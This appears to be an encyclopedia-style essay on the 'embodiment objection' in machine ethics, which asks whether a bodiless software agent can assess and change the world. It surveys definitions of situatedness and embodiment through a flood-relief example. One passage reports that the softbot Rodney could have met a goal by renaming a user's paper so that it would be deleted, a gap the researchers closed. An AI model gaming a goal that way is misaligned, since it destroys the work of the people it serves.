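# Whether a software agent must be embodied to evaluate and change the world it describes

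## The objection and the kinds of agent it concerns

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the embodiment objection is the argument that a computer program with no body cannot be an ethical agent, because it stands outside the human world and can neither assess that world properly nor act in it. The objection mainly concerns machine ethics, which studies how to build machines that make moral decisions and whether anyone should. An ethical agent here is one that reasons about what is right and acts on the result, whether or not anyone can blame it afterwards. A software agent is a program without a robot body that takes in information and acts on its own towards goals. A robot is a program-controlled machine with a physical body, sensors and moving parts.

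Suppose a river floods a town overnight and two shelters, a school and a clinic, ask for evacuation. The relief service has one boat. The school holds forty people and has a dry upper floor. The clinic holds nine, two of whom depend on bottled oxygen. A program at the relief service has spent the night writing situation reports for the staff, but the staff are now out of reach, so the program must decide where the boat goes and send the order to the crew. In a second version of the case, a robot at the landing stage faces the same choice. It runs the same program, with the same rules about whom to help first, but it can see the water and take hold of the boat. If the embodiment objection is sound, only the robot is even a candidate for making that choice as an ethical agent.

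Philosophers of machine ethics have used relief work as an example for some time. In *SophoLab*, a 2007 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wiegel imagined artificial relief agents in flooded areas, or in mountain villages after an earthquake, that must decide who gets aid when there is too little for everyone. In a proposition defended alongside the thesis, he argued that such agents are possible and desirable within a few decades, and that they will have to solve moral dilemmas on their own. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, called the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina incompetent. He wrote that a machine able to track large amounts of information and direct supplies might one day decide whom to help first more competently and fairly than people did. Wiegel's agents would need some means of getting to places that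 people can hardly reach, whereas Moor's machine could do most of the job from a server room.

### Sensors and effectors

Computer scientists commonly define an agent by how it interacts with its environment. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) adopts a textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands, legs and mouth. A robot senses with cameras and infrared range finders and acts with its moving parts. A software agent uses communication channels for both.

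In the flood, the program's sensors are the text messages from the two shelters, the data feed from the river gauge and whatever maps and records it can query. Its effectors are the messages it sends, such as an order to the crew, a request for fuel or a payment. Even when it only wrote reports, it had a kind of effector, because the reports changed what the staff believed and therefore where they sent people. With its radio, the robot can do everything the program can do by message, and its camera and arm let it do more.

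An objector therefore gains little by claiming that a program has no contact with its surroundings. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic mention an earlier classification that allows for agents with no perception, completely cut off from their environment, but they point out that this does not fit the textbook definition. The flood program does have contact, since it receives and sends words and numbers. The objector has to show that this is the wrong sort of contact, or too little of it. The definition allows such an argument, and Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic themselves class people, animals and robots together as physical agents and put software agents in a separate class of "mental" ones, though they treat all of them as agents.

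### Moor's four levels

An agent has to meet few requirements, but an ethical agent has to meet more. How many more depends on what "ethical" means, and most machine ethicists answer that question with a scale that Moor first published in 2006.

The lowest kind is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples are a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety or security, as in a cash machine that gives out the right sum or a cockpit device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts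 between principles in a way that fits the facts. Moor says they act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something). His main example is normal adult humans.

The embodiment objection concerns explicit and full ethical agents, because they have to assess situations that their designers did not foresee. It does not apply to ethical impact agents or implicit ethical agents. Moor lists a personal computer controlled by a virus, which can send junk mail to thousands of people, as an implicit *un*ethical agent, although it does all of its harm through a network. In the flooded town, a circuit that sounds a siren when the river passes a fixed mark is an implicit ethical agent whether or not it sits in a robot. An ethical agent in the sense defined above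 is at least an explicit one, so the objection concerns it.

Moor recommends explicit ethical agents as the target for research because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. He regards computers' lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection to the whole enterprise, but *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his later version of the same argument, adds that a disaster-relief machine may only have to do "well enough" within a limited set of situations. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* builds this into the scale by dividing explicit ethical agents into those that handle one domain and those that could handle nearly any. Its examples of the narrow kind vary in whether they have or control a body. The Ethical Governor applies the rules of war to autonomous weapons, while MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on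 conflicts between duties, neither has a body nor operates one. The third example is a hypothetical self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane before an unavoidable crash and swerves towards the smaller number.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, objects that Moor never defines a moral agent, so one can still dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. It contrasts Moor's scale with a much stricter definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who requires intentional mental states, free choice, deliberation about what one ought to do, and a correct grasp of moral rules in standard cases. Himma adds that moral agents must be conscious, which present machines do not seem to be. On a definition like his, the robot at the landing stage and the program at the relief service both fail for the same reason. That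 objection applies to machines in general, whereas the embodiment objection is interesting only if it can rule out the program without ruling out the robot. Moor's scale lets one ask that narrower question because it sets consciousness aside until the top level. The scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it as a tool for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### The argument in premises

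Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. An ethical agent must assess situations in the human world and act to change them.
2. Only an agent situated in that world can do this.
3. Being situated requires a body.
4. A software agent has no body.

Therefore a software agent cannot be an ethical agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 looks safe because the definition of a software agent already excludes a robot body, though someone might say that the physical hardware a program runs on counts as a body. Premise 1 requires both assessment and action, and a machine could do one without the other. Moor includes computers that only give ethical advice in his subject. Under premise 1, such a computer would not be an ethical agent unless giving advice counts as changing things.

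The objection depends mostly on the word "situated", which links premise 2 to premise 3. To be situated is to be in a changing environment that one can both sense and alter. Computer scientists readily apply the word to programs. Wiegel takes from the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings a definition of an agent as a computer system "situated in some environment" and capable of flexible, autonomous action there. Wiegel reads this definition as covering programs and *excluding* robots, which are computers with extra hardware. If premise 2 uses "situated" in this sense, premise 3 is false. The objector can reply that premise 2 needs a richer sense, one that a data feed does not satisfy. But then premise 2 is no longer obvious, and the objector must explain what the richer sense adds and why ethical agency depends on it. Much also depends on what counts as a body, which is disputed.

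Premise 2 could rest on any of at least four things a body would supply, and people who share the intuition that the program is not equipped for the task may have different ones in mind.

One reason a body might matter is that it carries good sensors to the right place, which gives the agent better evidence. The robot sees that water has reached the clinic's window sills, while the program has a gauge reading from twenty minutes ago and a message from a frightened volunteer who may have miscounted the patients.

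Another worry is that even a program that receives perfect reports might not understand what they are about. This is a worry about grounding, the connection between an agent's words or internal states and the things they stand for. A person who reads the word "drowning" knows something about water and breath that did not come from reading, while the word reaches the program only alongside other words.

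Someone could also grant that the program knows the facts and understands the sentences, but object that it lacks moral concern. On this view, nothing matters to the program because it has never been cold or afraid and has no stake in whether the nine patients live. Moor discusses a related problem, that machines without empathy may overlook human needs, and suggests giving them a theory of those needs and behavioural signs to watch for. They could then infer people's emotions without having any themselves. It is a further question whether such inference is enough for moral judgement, and the same question applies to the robot, since a camera and an arm do not give a machine feelings.

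The last is the power to act. The robot can push off by itself, but the program can only order the boat to the clinic, and the order has no effect unless the crew reads and obeys it.

An agent can have one of these four without the others. A live video link to both shelters would give the program most of the robot's evidence but none of its ability to act. Remote control of the boat's motor would give the program most of that ability but none of the evidence. Neither change would resolve the doubt about understanding, and a robot with excellent eyes and strong arms might still lack moral concern. An argument that a body is needed for one of the four therefore doesn't show that it is needed for the others, and anyone defending premise 2 has to specify which one they mean.

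The best-known reply to the objection compares the software agent to a robot with faulty sensors. Such a robot is badly informed about the scene, but nobody thinks a cracked camera disqualifies it from being an agent. According to this reply, the software agent's defect is also poor information, which is a matter of degree.

### How machine ethics has treated agents without bodies

Most writers in machine ethics have not treated embodiment as an important distinction between agents. They commonly apply the field's usual term, "artificial moral agent", to both programs and robots. Moor prefers the phrase "robot ethics" but includes "both software and hardware agents" among his robots. Formosa and Ryan use "bot" for artificial moral agents with or without bodies, and count advisory programs and conversation bots among those without. They reserve "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit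 and full ethical agents, reasoning that no one disputes the case for machines that are merely safe. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, use "machine" for both software and embodied systems such as robots. They write of "ethical machines" rather than "agents" because the meaning of "agent" is so contested.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who criticize the project of building artificial moral agents, define such agents as robots that reason about moral matters without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan, who set out to answer these critics, quote the definition and then widen it. They say they do this to keep things simple, and they give no separate argument for it.

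Usage of this kind does not refute the embodiment objection, because a field can agree to call programs moral agents and still be mistaken about what programs can do. Moor comes closer to an argument. His list of obstacles that might keep a machine from being an explicit ethical agent includes the lack of consciousness, free will, empathy and common sense, but not the lack of a body. His answer to the worry about consciousness shows why. A chess program plays chess without being conscious; what matters is that it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He thinks the same is true of ethics. He proposes testing a machine by comparing its decisions with human judgements about the case or by asking it to justify them, and a program that communicates only in text could take either test. An objector can accept that adequate information, processed well, is enough and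 still doubt that a program without a body could get it. In chess, the positions of the pieces are all the information there is. It is much less clear what information about two flooded shelters would be adequate, and whether it could all arrive through a message channel.

Wiegel, who built the agents he discusses, is more guarded. SophoLab is a set of methods and programs for turning a moral theory into something a computer can run, so that philosophers can experiment with it. His agents have beliefs, desires and intentions, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's model of practical reasoning, to which Wiegel adds a logic of obligation and permission. He ran three sets of experiments.

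In one experiment, Wiegel tried to give an agent a prohibition, such as the one on killing. A list of forbidden acts did not work, because there are indefinitely many ways to kill someone. He concluded that such commands pick out classes of action by their outcome, for instance that a person's heart no longer beats. An agent that obeys the command must have some conception of what its actions bring about. In another experiment, groups of agents voted under two versions of utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare. Some agents judged each vote by its own expected results, and others followed a general rule. The agents that judged case by case did better when information about the other voters was easy to get, and the rule-followers did better when it was hard to get. The third experiment dealt with medical privacy in the insurance business, where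 data about one applicant pass through many hands. Wiegel wrapped the data in an agent whose goal was to keep them from people with no right to them. A body would be of little use to this agent, because the disclosures it guards against happen inside the systems where it already operates.

These agents aim at Moor's explicit level. They lack the "physical embodiment of a machine", which Wiegel calls a clear limitation of the research, and one that for his purposes removes questions of perception and space. It removes them because all the information the agents receive is what programmers call strongly typed: an agent knows in advance what sort of information is coming, though not what it will be. In the flooded town, the agent would receive a message with labelled fields for the shelter, the number of people and the depth of the water, rather than a photograph or a shaky voice on the telephone.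 Somebody has already decided which features of the scene matter and sorted them before the agent begins to reason.

Wiegel's experiments are evidence that a program can do some moral reasoning over facts it already has, but they are hardly evidence about premises 2 and 3, since his designs bypass the question of how an agent without a body gets its facts in open surroundings. He says he cannot tell what difference embodiment would make, but he thinks it could be large, particularly for what agents can know. He expects a later generation of moral agents to have physical bodies, yet he does not suggest that bodies alone would solve the problem. He thinks the biggest challenge for artificial moral agents is moral epistemology, the question of how an agent gets from the natural features of a scene to its moral ones, and he expects designers to go on labelling the inputs for the near future.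 A camera on the robot would show the clinic with water at the sills, but something would still have to pick out, from that picture, the two patients on oxygen as a reason to send the boat there first.

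## What it takes to be embodied or situated

Premise 3 of the embodiment objection is that being situated requires a body, and premise 4 is that a software agent has none. Artificial intelligence researchers argued about both in the 1990s, largely because they disagreed over whether to build robots or programs. They produced several definitions of embodiment, and whether the two premises are true depends on the definition.

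### Brooks's case for robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished being situated from being embodied in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). A robot is situated, in his sense, if it deals with the "here and now" of the world instead of abstract descriptions, so that its surroundings directly influence its behaviour. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses.

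Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, compared an airline reservation system with an industrial spray-painting robot to show that a machine can be situated or embodied without being both. The reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes, but it isn't embodied, since it only sends and receives messages. The painting robot is embodied because it has a physical body and must correct for gravity. It isn't situated, because it runs through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it.

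This comparison already counts against premise 3. The relief service's flood program resembles the reservation system because it receives messages from the shelters and the river gauge, and its orders vary with them. Brooks was a leading advocate of giving machines bodies, yet by his definitions the program is situated even though it has no body.

He wanted robots because of the failures of programs that reasoned over descriptions. The standard example was Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. Shakey's camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which turned them into sentences of formal logic. A planning program worked out a series of actions from those sentences before the robot moved. This worked because the engineers had prepared the rooms, leaving them bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, lighting the plain walls carefully, and fitting dark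 baseboards so that the camera could find the edge of the floor. In later robots of the same general design, one round of sensing, modelling, planning and acting could take from one to five minutes or more, and the world could change a good deal in that time. In some of Shakey's runs, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block. The robot did not perceive the move, though it might notice later that something was different.

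Brooks proposed that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of a stored model. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." His robot Allen used sonar to avoid walls and people walking past, with few steps between sensing and moving. In the flood, a program that modelled the town at midnight and planned from that model until morning might send the boat to a clinic that neighbours had already emptied. The program could guard against this by asking the clinic or reading the gauge again before giving the order. Brooks was objecting to old or idealised descriptions, and an agent can avoid those without having a body.

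Brooks gave two further reasons for giving agents bodies. One is that only an embodied agent is fully validated as able to deal with the real world. Someone designing a robot to cross a room can't assume, as the designer of a simulation can, that perception is reliable and every action succeeds. This is a good reason to test agents under real conditions, but it doesn't show that those conditions have to be physical. A body doesn't guarantee a fair test either, because, as Brooks noted, researchers can simplify a robot's physical surroundings. Shakey's engineers did this.

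Brooks's other reason was that a program's symbols need a physical connection to the world to have meaning. Without one, the program can explain each symbol only with more symbols, without end. This is a version of the worry about grounding, and it doesn't change the definition of "situated", since Brooks still calls the reservation system situated even though it has no such connection.

### Etzioni's software robots

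Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied directly to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He argued that even researchers who want complete agents in real environments don't need to build robots, which are "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for the field. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and he called the agents that work in them softbots, short for software robots.

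Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe one of these agents, a program called Rodney that worked in UNIX, an operating system that people can control by typing commands. Rodney's effectors were commands that change something, such as compressing a file, and its sensors were commands that report something, such as listing the files in a directory. A user could ask it to display any new post on a market bulletin board that contained the word "bicycle", or to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group. It could also wait until midnight and compress all files larger than ten megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week.

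The difficulties Rodney faced came from the real computer systems it worked in, whereas the designer of a simulated world has to invent them. No agent can know the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach. People log in and out and rename and delete files, so what Rodney believed a minute ago may now be false. Etzioni and his colleagues therefore let it treat a statement as true, false or unknown. They also had it alternate between planning and acting, so it could carry out one step, look at the result, and use what it learned to plan the next.

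Etzioni and colleagues also had to separate finding something out from making it true. Suppose a user wants to delete a file named "core-dump" and Rodney has to find it first. If Rodney's goal is only that some file have that name, it can succeed by renaming the file that holds the user's paper, which the next step will then delete. The researchers prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out without changing them. Unlike a mistake in a simulated world of toy blocks, this one would have destroyed a real person's work, even though it didn't involve a body.

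A later version, described in Etzioni and Weld's *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), reached further. Its sensors included early internet services for finding files, documents and people. Its effectors included file transfer, remote login and email, and an agent that can send email can change what people know and do.

These programs meet the demand for situatedness because they sense a changing environment that they know only in part, alter it, and adjust to what happens. Rodney is good evidence that an agent can be situated without a body, but it is less clear how much this helps the flood program. Etzioni and his colleagues recommended software environments partly because they let researchers avoid hard problems such as noisy sensors and the representation of liquids and shapes. That is an advantage for someone studying planning, but whoever assesses a flooded town has to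 judge the water's depth from an unreliable gauge and a frightened volunteer's report. Rodney is therefore no evidence that a situated agent without a body can assess a flood.

### Embodiment without a physical body

Other researchers widened the notion of embodiment. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, held that software with no body "in the usual physical sense" can be intelligent, as long as it is embodied in a different sense, as an autonomous agent structurally coupled to its environment.

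Franklin defines an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment, perceives what is there, and keeps acting on its surroundings to further an agenda of its own. The agent's actions must also affect what it senses later. Franklin applies to agents the term "structural coupling", which comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In Franklin's use, an agent is coupled to its environment when its design fits that environment well enough for it to sense what is relevant to its needs and act to meet them.

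His examples include three programs. Sumpy moved around a UNIX file system, compressing some files and backing up others, and put itself to sleep when the system was busy. It used a layered control design that Brooks had developed for mobile robots. Virtual Mattie, a clerical agent that could sense only incoming email, corresponded with seminar organisers in English and sent out announcements. Julia wandered through a text-based online game and talked to whoever was there.

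Franklin's definition doesn't cover every machine, because it requires an agent to have an agenda. A thermostat counts as a very simple agent because it acts to keep the temperature within a range. A program that prints payroll cheques does not count, because the user is the one acting and uses the program as a carpenter uses a hammer. The flood program was closer to the payroll program while it wrote reports that the staff had asked for. Once it had the goal of evacuating two buildings, and its orders affected which messages it received next, it was embodied in Franklin's sense.

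Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria*, dropped the agenda and offered a formal definition. Let *X* be a system and *E* an environment. *X* is embodied in *E* if both of the following hold at every time *t* at which *X* and *E* exist:

- some of the possible states of *E* can perturb the state of *X*;
- some of the possible states of *X* can perturb the state of *E*.

The definition requires only the capacity to perturb a state, meaning to disturb or change it, so a chatbot is embodied even while it waits for its next message. The definition doesn't mention matter because Quick and his colleagues wanted a notion that would apply equally to bacteria, robots and programs. They also treated embodiment as a matter of degree and suggested measuring the complexity of the interaction between system and environment, though they did not calculate any values. This complexity would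 depend partly on how much information the channels between system and environment can carry. The robot at the landing stage would probably score higher than the program at the relief service, but both would count as embodied to some degree.

Quick and colleagues tested their definition on Phenomorph, a program that followed links between web pages. They modelled it on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which alternates between swimming smoothly ("running") and tumbling in a random new direction, and which tumbles less when it meets nutrients. Keywords chosen by the user served as Phenomorph's nutrients. A page that contained them stimulated the program, and the level of stimulation set the odds that it would run or tumble. The program was still in development, and although it responded to different pages in different ways, it could not yet move towards information as the bacterium moves towards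 food. Quick and colleagues had shown that their definition can apply to a program on the web, but not that being embodied in this sense makes a program good at any task.

### From a rock to a living body

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke thought this definition too broad to be of much use. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), he illustrates the problem with an example he credits to Quick and his colleagues, a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra. The wind perturbs the rock and the rock perturbs the flow of air, so the rock counts as embodied in the tundra. Quick and his colleagues accept that embodiment alone does not guarantee any interesting interaction. But if a rock can be embodied, an objector can fairly say that this is not the kind of embodiment an ethical agent was supposed to need.

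Ziemke distinguishes six notions of embodiment, of which structural coupling is the widest. The second, historical embodiment, requires that an agent result from a history of interaction with its surroundings. In Alexander Riegler's version, which Ziemke quotes, a system is embodied if it has become competent in the environment in which it developed. Riegler allows that programs can meet this condition if they organised themselves and nobody explicitly designed them. A share-trading program might qualify if it learned its strategy on the exchange, but would not if a programmer wrote every rule.

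Physical embodiment requires a physical body, which rules out software agents but still includes the rock, tables and chairs. Brooks held a stricter version that also requires a connection to the physical world through sensors and motors. Ziemke decided not to list this version separately because he found it hard to say exactly what sensors and motors are and how they differ from other channels through which a system and its environment affect each other. The objector has a similar difficulty, because they need to explain why a camera gives an agent the right kind of contact when a data feed does not.

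A narrower notion, which Ziemke calls organismoid embodiment, requires a body that resembles an organism's in its form or in its capacities for sensing and moving. Humanoid robots are the obvious example, but he also describes a small wheeled robot that modelled how crickets move towards a call. Its builders placed two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing helped the robot respond to certain sound frequencies, which left its program less processing to do. The robot's body therefore did some of the work of thinking, although a program in another room would get the same help if it received the signals from those two microphones.

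Organismic embodiment requires a living body. The idea goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who contrasted a watch, which is assembled from ready-made parts, with a newt, which grows from a single cell and whose organs develop out of the growing whole. Maturana and Varela called living things autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own components. Ziemke argued in *Are Robots Embodied?* that even robots that learn lack this kind of embodiment, because they have no needs they must meet to continue existing, and a designer or observer always decides whether they have succeeded.

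Some of the notions described so far are special cases of others. A living body is organism-like and has a history, an organism-like body is physical, and anything with a physical body or a history of this kind is coupled to its surroundings. Ziemke adds social embodiment, the part that posture, gesture and facial expression play when people deal with one another. He treats it as largely a separate question because it concerns what bodies do in social interaction, not which kind of body thinking requires.

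### Six cases

The table below shows the results of applying the definitions to the same six cases. Etzioni proposed no formal definition, so his column shows whether the agent senses and acts in a real environment.

| Case | Brooks: situated | Brooks: embodied | Etzioni: acts in a real environment | Franklin: coupled agent | Quick and colleagues: mutual perturbation | Ziemke: living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
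| Chatbot without tools | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Program that trades shares | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that uses a web browser | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Character in a simulated world | No | No | No | Yes, in the simulation | Yes, in the simulation | No |
| Human drone pilot | Yes | Yes, in the control room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the control room |
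| Warehouse robot | Yes, if it reacts to what it senses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The chatbot is the hardest case to classify. Like the reservation system, it receives messages and sends replies. But Brooks also complained about programs that are given one problem after another to solve, without taking part in a continuing world, and a chatbot without tools fits that description fairly well. Under Franklin's definition, its classification depends largely on whether it has an agenda or the user is simply acting through it.

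The trading program is a much clearer case. It senses prices, its orders can move them, and it then has to deal with the prices it helped move. Similarly, a browser agent fills in a form and then reads the resulting page.

The warehouse robot is embodied on every definition except the one that requires life. But Brooks later described a stricter kind of embodiment that many such robots might lack. In his 2002 book, quoted on Brown University's web page *Matsushita prototype robot vacuum*, he says the full extent of the creature has to be inside its body. Shakey would fail this test because a separate computer did its reasoning, and so would a warehouse robot that takes its route from a central server.

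The drone pilot has every kind of body that Ziemke lists, but is connected to the site where a missile lands only by a radio link that carries pictures one way and commands the other. Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), in *Understanding Intelligence*, count an imaginary robot, too far away for remote control, as situated because it gets all its information through its own sensors as it interacts with its surroundings. If the drone's camera does not count as the pilot's own sensor, the pilot is not situated at the site. Yet nobody would conclude that the pilot cannot be an ethical agent there, or has no responsibility for whom the missile kills. An objector therefore can't require the agent's body to be where its actions take effect. Some writers who connect moral agency with bodies have loosened the requirement themselves. DeBaets accepts remote and distributed bodies, and Cruz allows for virtual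 ones.

### The dilemma for the objector

If coupling or mutual perturbation is enough for embodiment, the trading program and the browser agent are embodied, and premise 4 is false. The objector may answer that this stretches the word and that, as Franklin himself says, such programs have no body in the ordinary sense. Premise 4 then holds, but premise 3 fails, because the same programs sense and alter a changing environment without such a body.

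A narrower definition of embodiment makes premise 4 true, because the trading program has no wheels, arms or metabolism. But the objector then has to explain why an agent needs those things to be situated in whatever sense ethical agency requires. Ziemke's list doesn't explain this. He says that hands, arms and legs may well be essential to human-like thinking, but that the notion of an organism-like body doesn't tell us why. He also admits that he hasn't argued that the more specific kinds of body make substantially different kinds of thinking possible.

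The narrowest definition, which requires a living body, excludes both the robot at the landing stage and the program, as Himma's strict definition of a moral agent did. The objection then no longer separates software from robots.

Despite this dilemma, a particular kind of body might be necessary for evidence, understanding, moral concern or action, but a definition of "embodied" can't show that it is.

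### Situated in a network but not in the human world

The objector would do better to argue that a system can be situated in one world but not another than to insist on a definition. Franklin says an agent is always an agent with respect to some environment, and on the definition of Quick and his colleagues, a system is embodied *in* something. A character in a simulation can be thoroughly coupled to its simulated world and have no contact with ours. The objector can say that Rodney is likewise situated in a file system, and the trading program in an exchange's computers, but that neither is situated in the human world, which premise 1 requires an ethical agent to assess and change.

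Whether this works depends on where the network stops and the human world begins. If *E* in the definition of mutual perturbation is the flooded town, the program counts as embodied in the town as well as in the network. When the river rises, the gauge reading changes, and so does the program's state. When the program orders the boat to the clinic and the crew obeys, the boat moves and nine people may get out. Rodney's bulletin board is also part of the human world, since a person with a bicycle to sell wrote the post. By contrast, what happens in the simulated character's world need not affect anyone outside it.

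The program depends on a gauge, a volunteer and a crew for its contact with the world, as would a human dispatcher working by telephone from the same office that night. Someone could object that this contact is indirect, while Brooks wanted agents that experience the world directly, but nobody would say that the dispatcher was outside the human world.

The natural response is that the dispatcher has lived in that world. She has been cold and wet, climbed stairs and sat in boats, and she draws on this experience when she reads messages. This seems to be the objector's strongest answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related point in 1996, in a passage quoted by Ziemke about neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Dreyfus thought that nothing could be more alien to our form of life than a network with no up or down, front or back, inside or outside. He considered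 the odds "overwhelming" that such a network would not learn to generalise as people do, and he concluded that researchers would have to put neural networks into humanoid robots. His claim is about what a program can learn and understand, and it could be true even of a program thoroughly connected to human affairs. Judging it requires evidence about what programs without bodies actually learn.

A robot body may also not bring a machine into the human world in the sense the objector now has in mind. Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, in a 1948 paper, imagined building a machine with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers in place of parts of a human body. Turing remarked that it would still "have no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people, and he recommended starting with games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. By that standard,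 the robot at the landing stage is not much better placed than the program, since it has no contact with these human interests either.

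## The comparison with a robot whose sensors are faulty

Someone who makes the faulty-sensor reply can concede that the program at the relief service is less able than the robot at the landing stage to see what is happening in the town. The reply starts from the fact that a robot can also see badly. If the robot's camera has a cracked lens, it may mistake a wet road for open water and misjudge which shelter the boat can reach.

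1. A robot with faulty sensors misjudges its surroundings.
2. We call such a robot badly informed. We don't conclude that it is incapable of assessing anything.
3. A software agent differs from this robot only in which information it lacks.
4. A software agent's lack of a body is therefore a defect of degree. It makes the agent's assessments worse, perhaps much worse, without making the agent incapable of assessment.

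We treat people as step 2 describes. Moral philosophers, as Wiegel notes, tend to judge an agent by the outcome it could reasonably have foreseen, given the information it had or could have been expected to acquire. Suppose a volunteer wrongly reports that the clinic is already empty, and a human dispatcher sends the boat to the school. Her mistake is excusable if she had no reason to doubt the volunteer and no time to check. If she had time to ring the clinic and didn't, she acted badly, but in both cases nobody doubts that she was assessing the situation.

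DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, treats the errors of artificial moral agents in much the same way. She expects them to make moral mistakes because they lack the knowledge to choose the best action, a failing they share with "all finite beings", or because faulty programming ranks competing goods wrongly. She thinks better sensors and decision systems can fix some of these problems. She still makes embodiment a condition of moral agency, but her reason is that a moral agent must have a real effect on the physical world, and a remote body is enough for that.

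Step 3 is the doubtful one. It seems true in the flood case because the robot and the program run the same software and differ only in their sensors and effectors. Whether it holds in other cases depends on how well other information can make up for a missing body, and on whether a body supplies anything besides information.

### Combining unreliable reports

Suppose the question is whether water has reached the clinic's ground floor, and both answers are equally likely before any evidence comes in. The robot's damaged camera gives the right answer 80% of the time. The program has no camera and relies on messages from volunteers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. With only one message, the program is less accurate than the robot.

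If three volunteers have each looked for themselves and their mistakes are independent, the program can accept the majority answer. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, nearly as often as the camera. With five independent volunteers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, so the program does better than the robot.

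In general, if an odd number *n* of volunteers are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* volunteers are right. This is the sum behind the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. When *p* is above one half, P(*n*) climbs towards certainty as *n* grows. When *p* is exactly one half, extra volunteers add nothing, and when it is lower, they make the majority less reliable.

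All of this depends on the reports being independent. If five volunteers are repeating what one man on the bridge told them, the majority is right only when he is, which is 70% of the time. It would still be 70% if five hundred people repeated his story.

The program also needs to know how good its sources are. If the river gauge always reads 30 centimetres low and the program knows this, it can add 30 centimetres to get the correct level. A sensor that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as the robot's camera to an agent that knows to reverse its answers. Random errors are harder to correct in a single reading, but an agent that knows how often they occur can give each source its proper weight. Suppose the robot sends the program a camera result indicating that the floor is wet, but two independent volunteers say it is dry. The odds in favour of a dry floor are (0.7/0.3)² to (0.8/0.2),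 or about 5.4 to 4, so the program should be about 58% confident that the floor is dry.

An agent can't make such corrections when a gauge is wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. A hidden link between sources causes a similar problem. The program should be about 93% confident in an answer if three independent volunteers agree on it, but only 70% confident if they are all repeating the man on the bridge, and the three messages might look exactly the same in both cases. An agent that mistakes a real emergency for a drill also has an unknown fault, and more messages of the same kind may not reveal it.

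To find an unknown fault, an agent has to compare one channel with another that works differently. The robot can check its camera by lowering its arm into the water, and the program can ask someone at the clinic to measure the depth with a broom handle. The robot probably has the advantage, because its makers can measure the camera's error rate in a workshop, whereas nobody has measured how often a frightened volunteer miscounts. But this advantage comes from testing, and a relief service that kept records from past floods could reduce it.

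### Winfield's consequence engine

A robot that has to choose between two shelters must estimate what would happen if the boat went to each of them, and no camera can show it that. It has to build a model of the town and assess the model, as the program does. It would therefore be misleading to object that this robot judges the clinic itself while the program judges only descriptions of the clinic, though that distinction may hold for an obstacle-avoiding robot such as Brooks's Allen.

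Engineers may give a robot the facts about its own body in a document. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an "Embodiment Profile" that lists facts such as the area the robot takes up on the ground and the limits of its movement. The software around the robot's controlling model loads the profile when the robot is deployed. Engineers can adapt the same software to a different robot by swapping the profile. With the wrong profile, a robot could misjudge whether it fits through a doorway even with a perfect camera.

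The roboticist Alan Winfield has tested robots that use a model of this sort to keep others from harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the central component a consequence engine. It is a simulator like those engineers use to test control programs before running them on real robots, except that it runs while the robot is working. It contains models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby, along with a copy of the robot's control program. The engine simulates the outcome of each of the robot's possible next actions in turn. Another component then rates the danger to everyone involved, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

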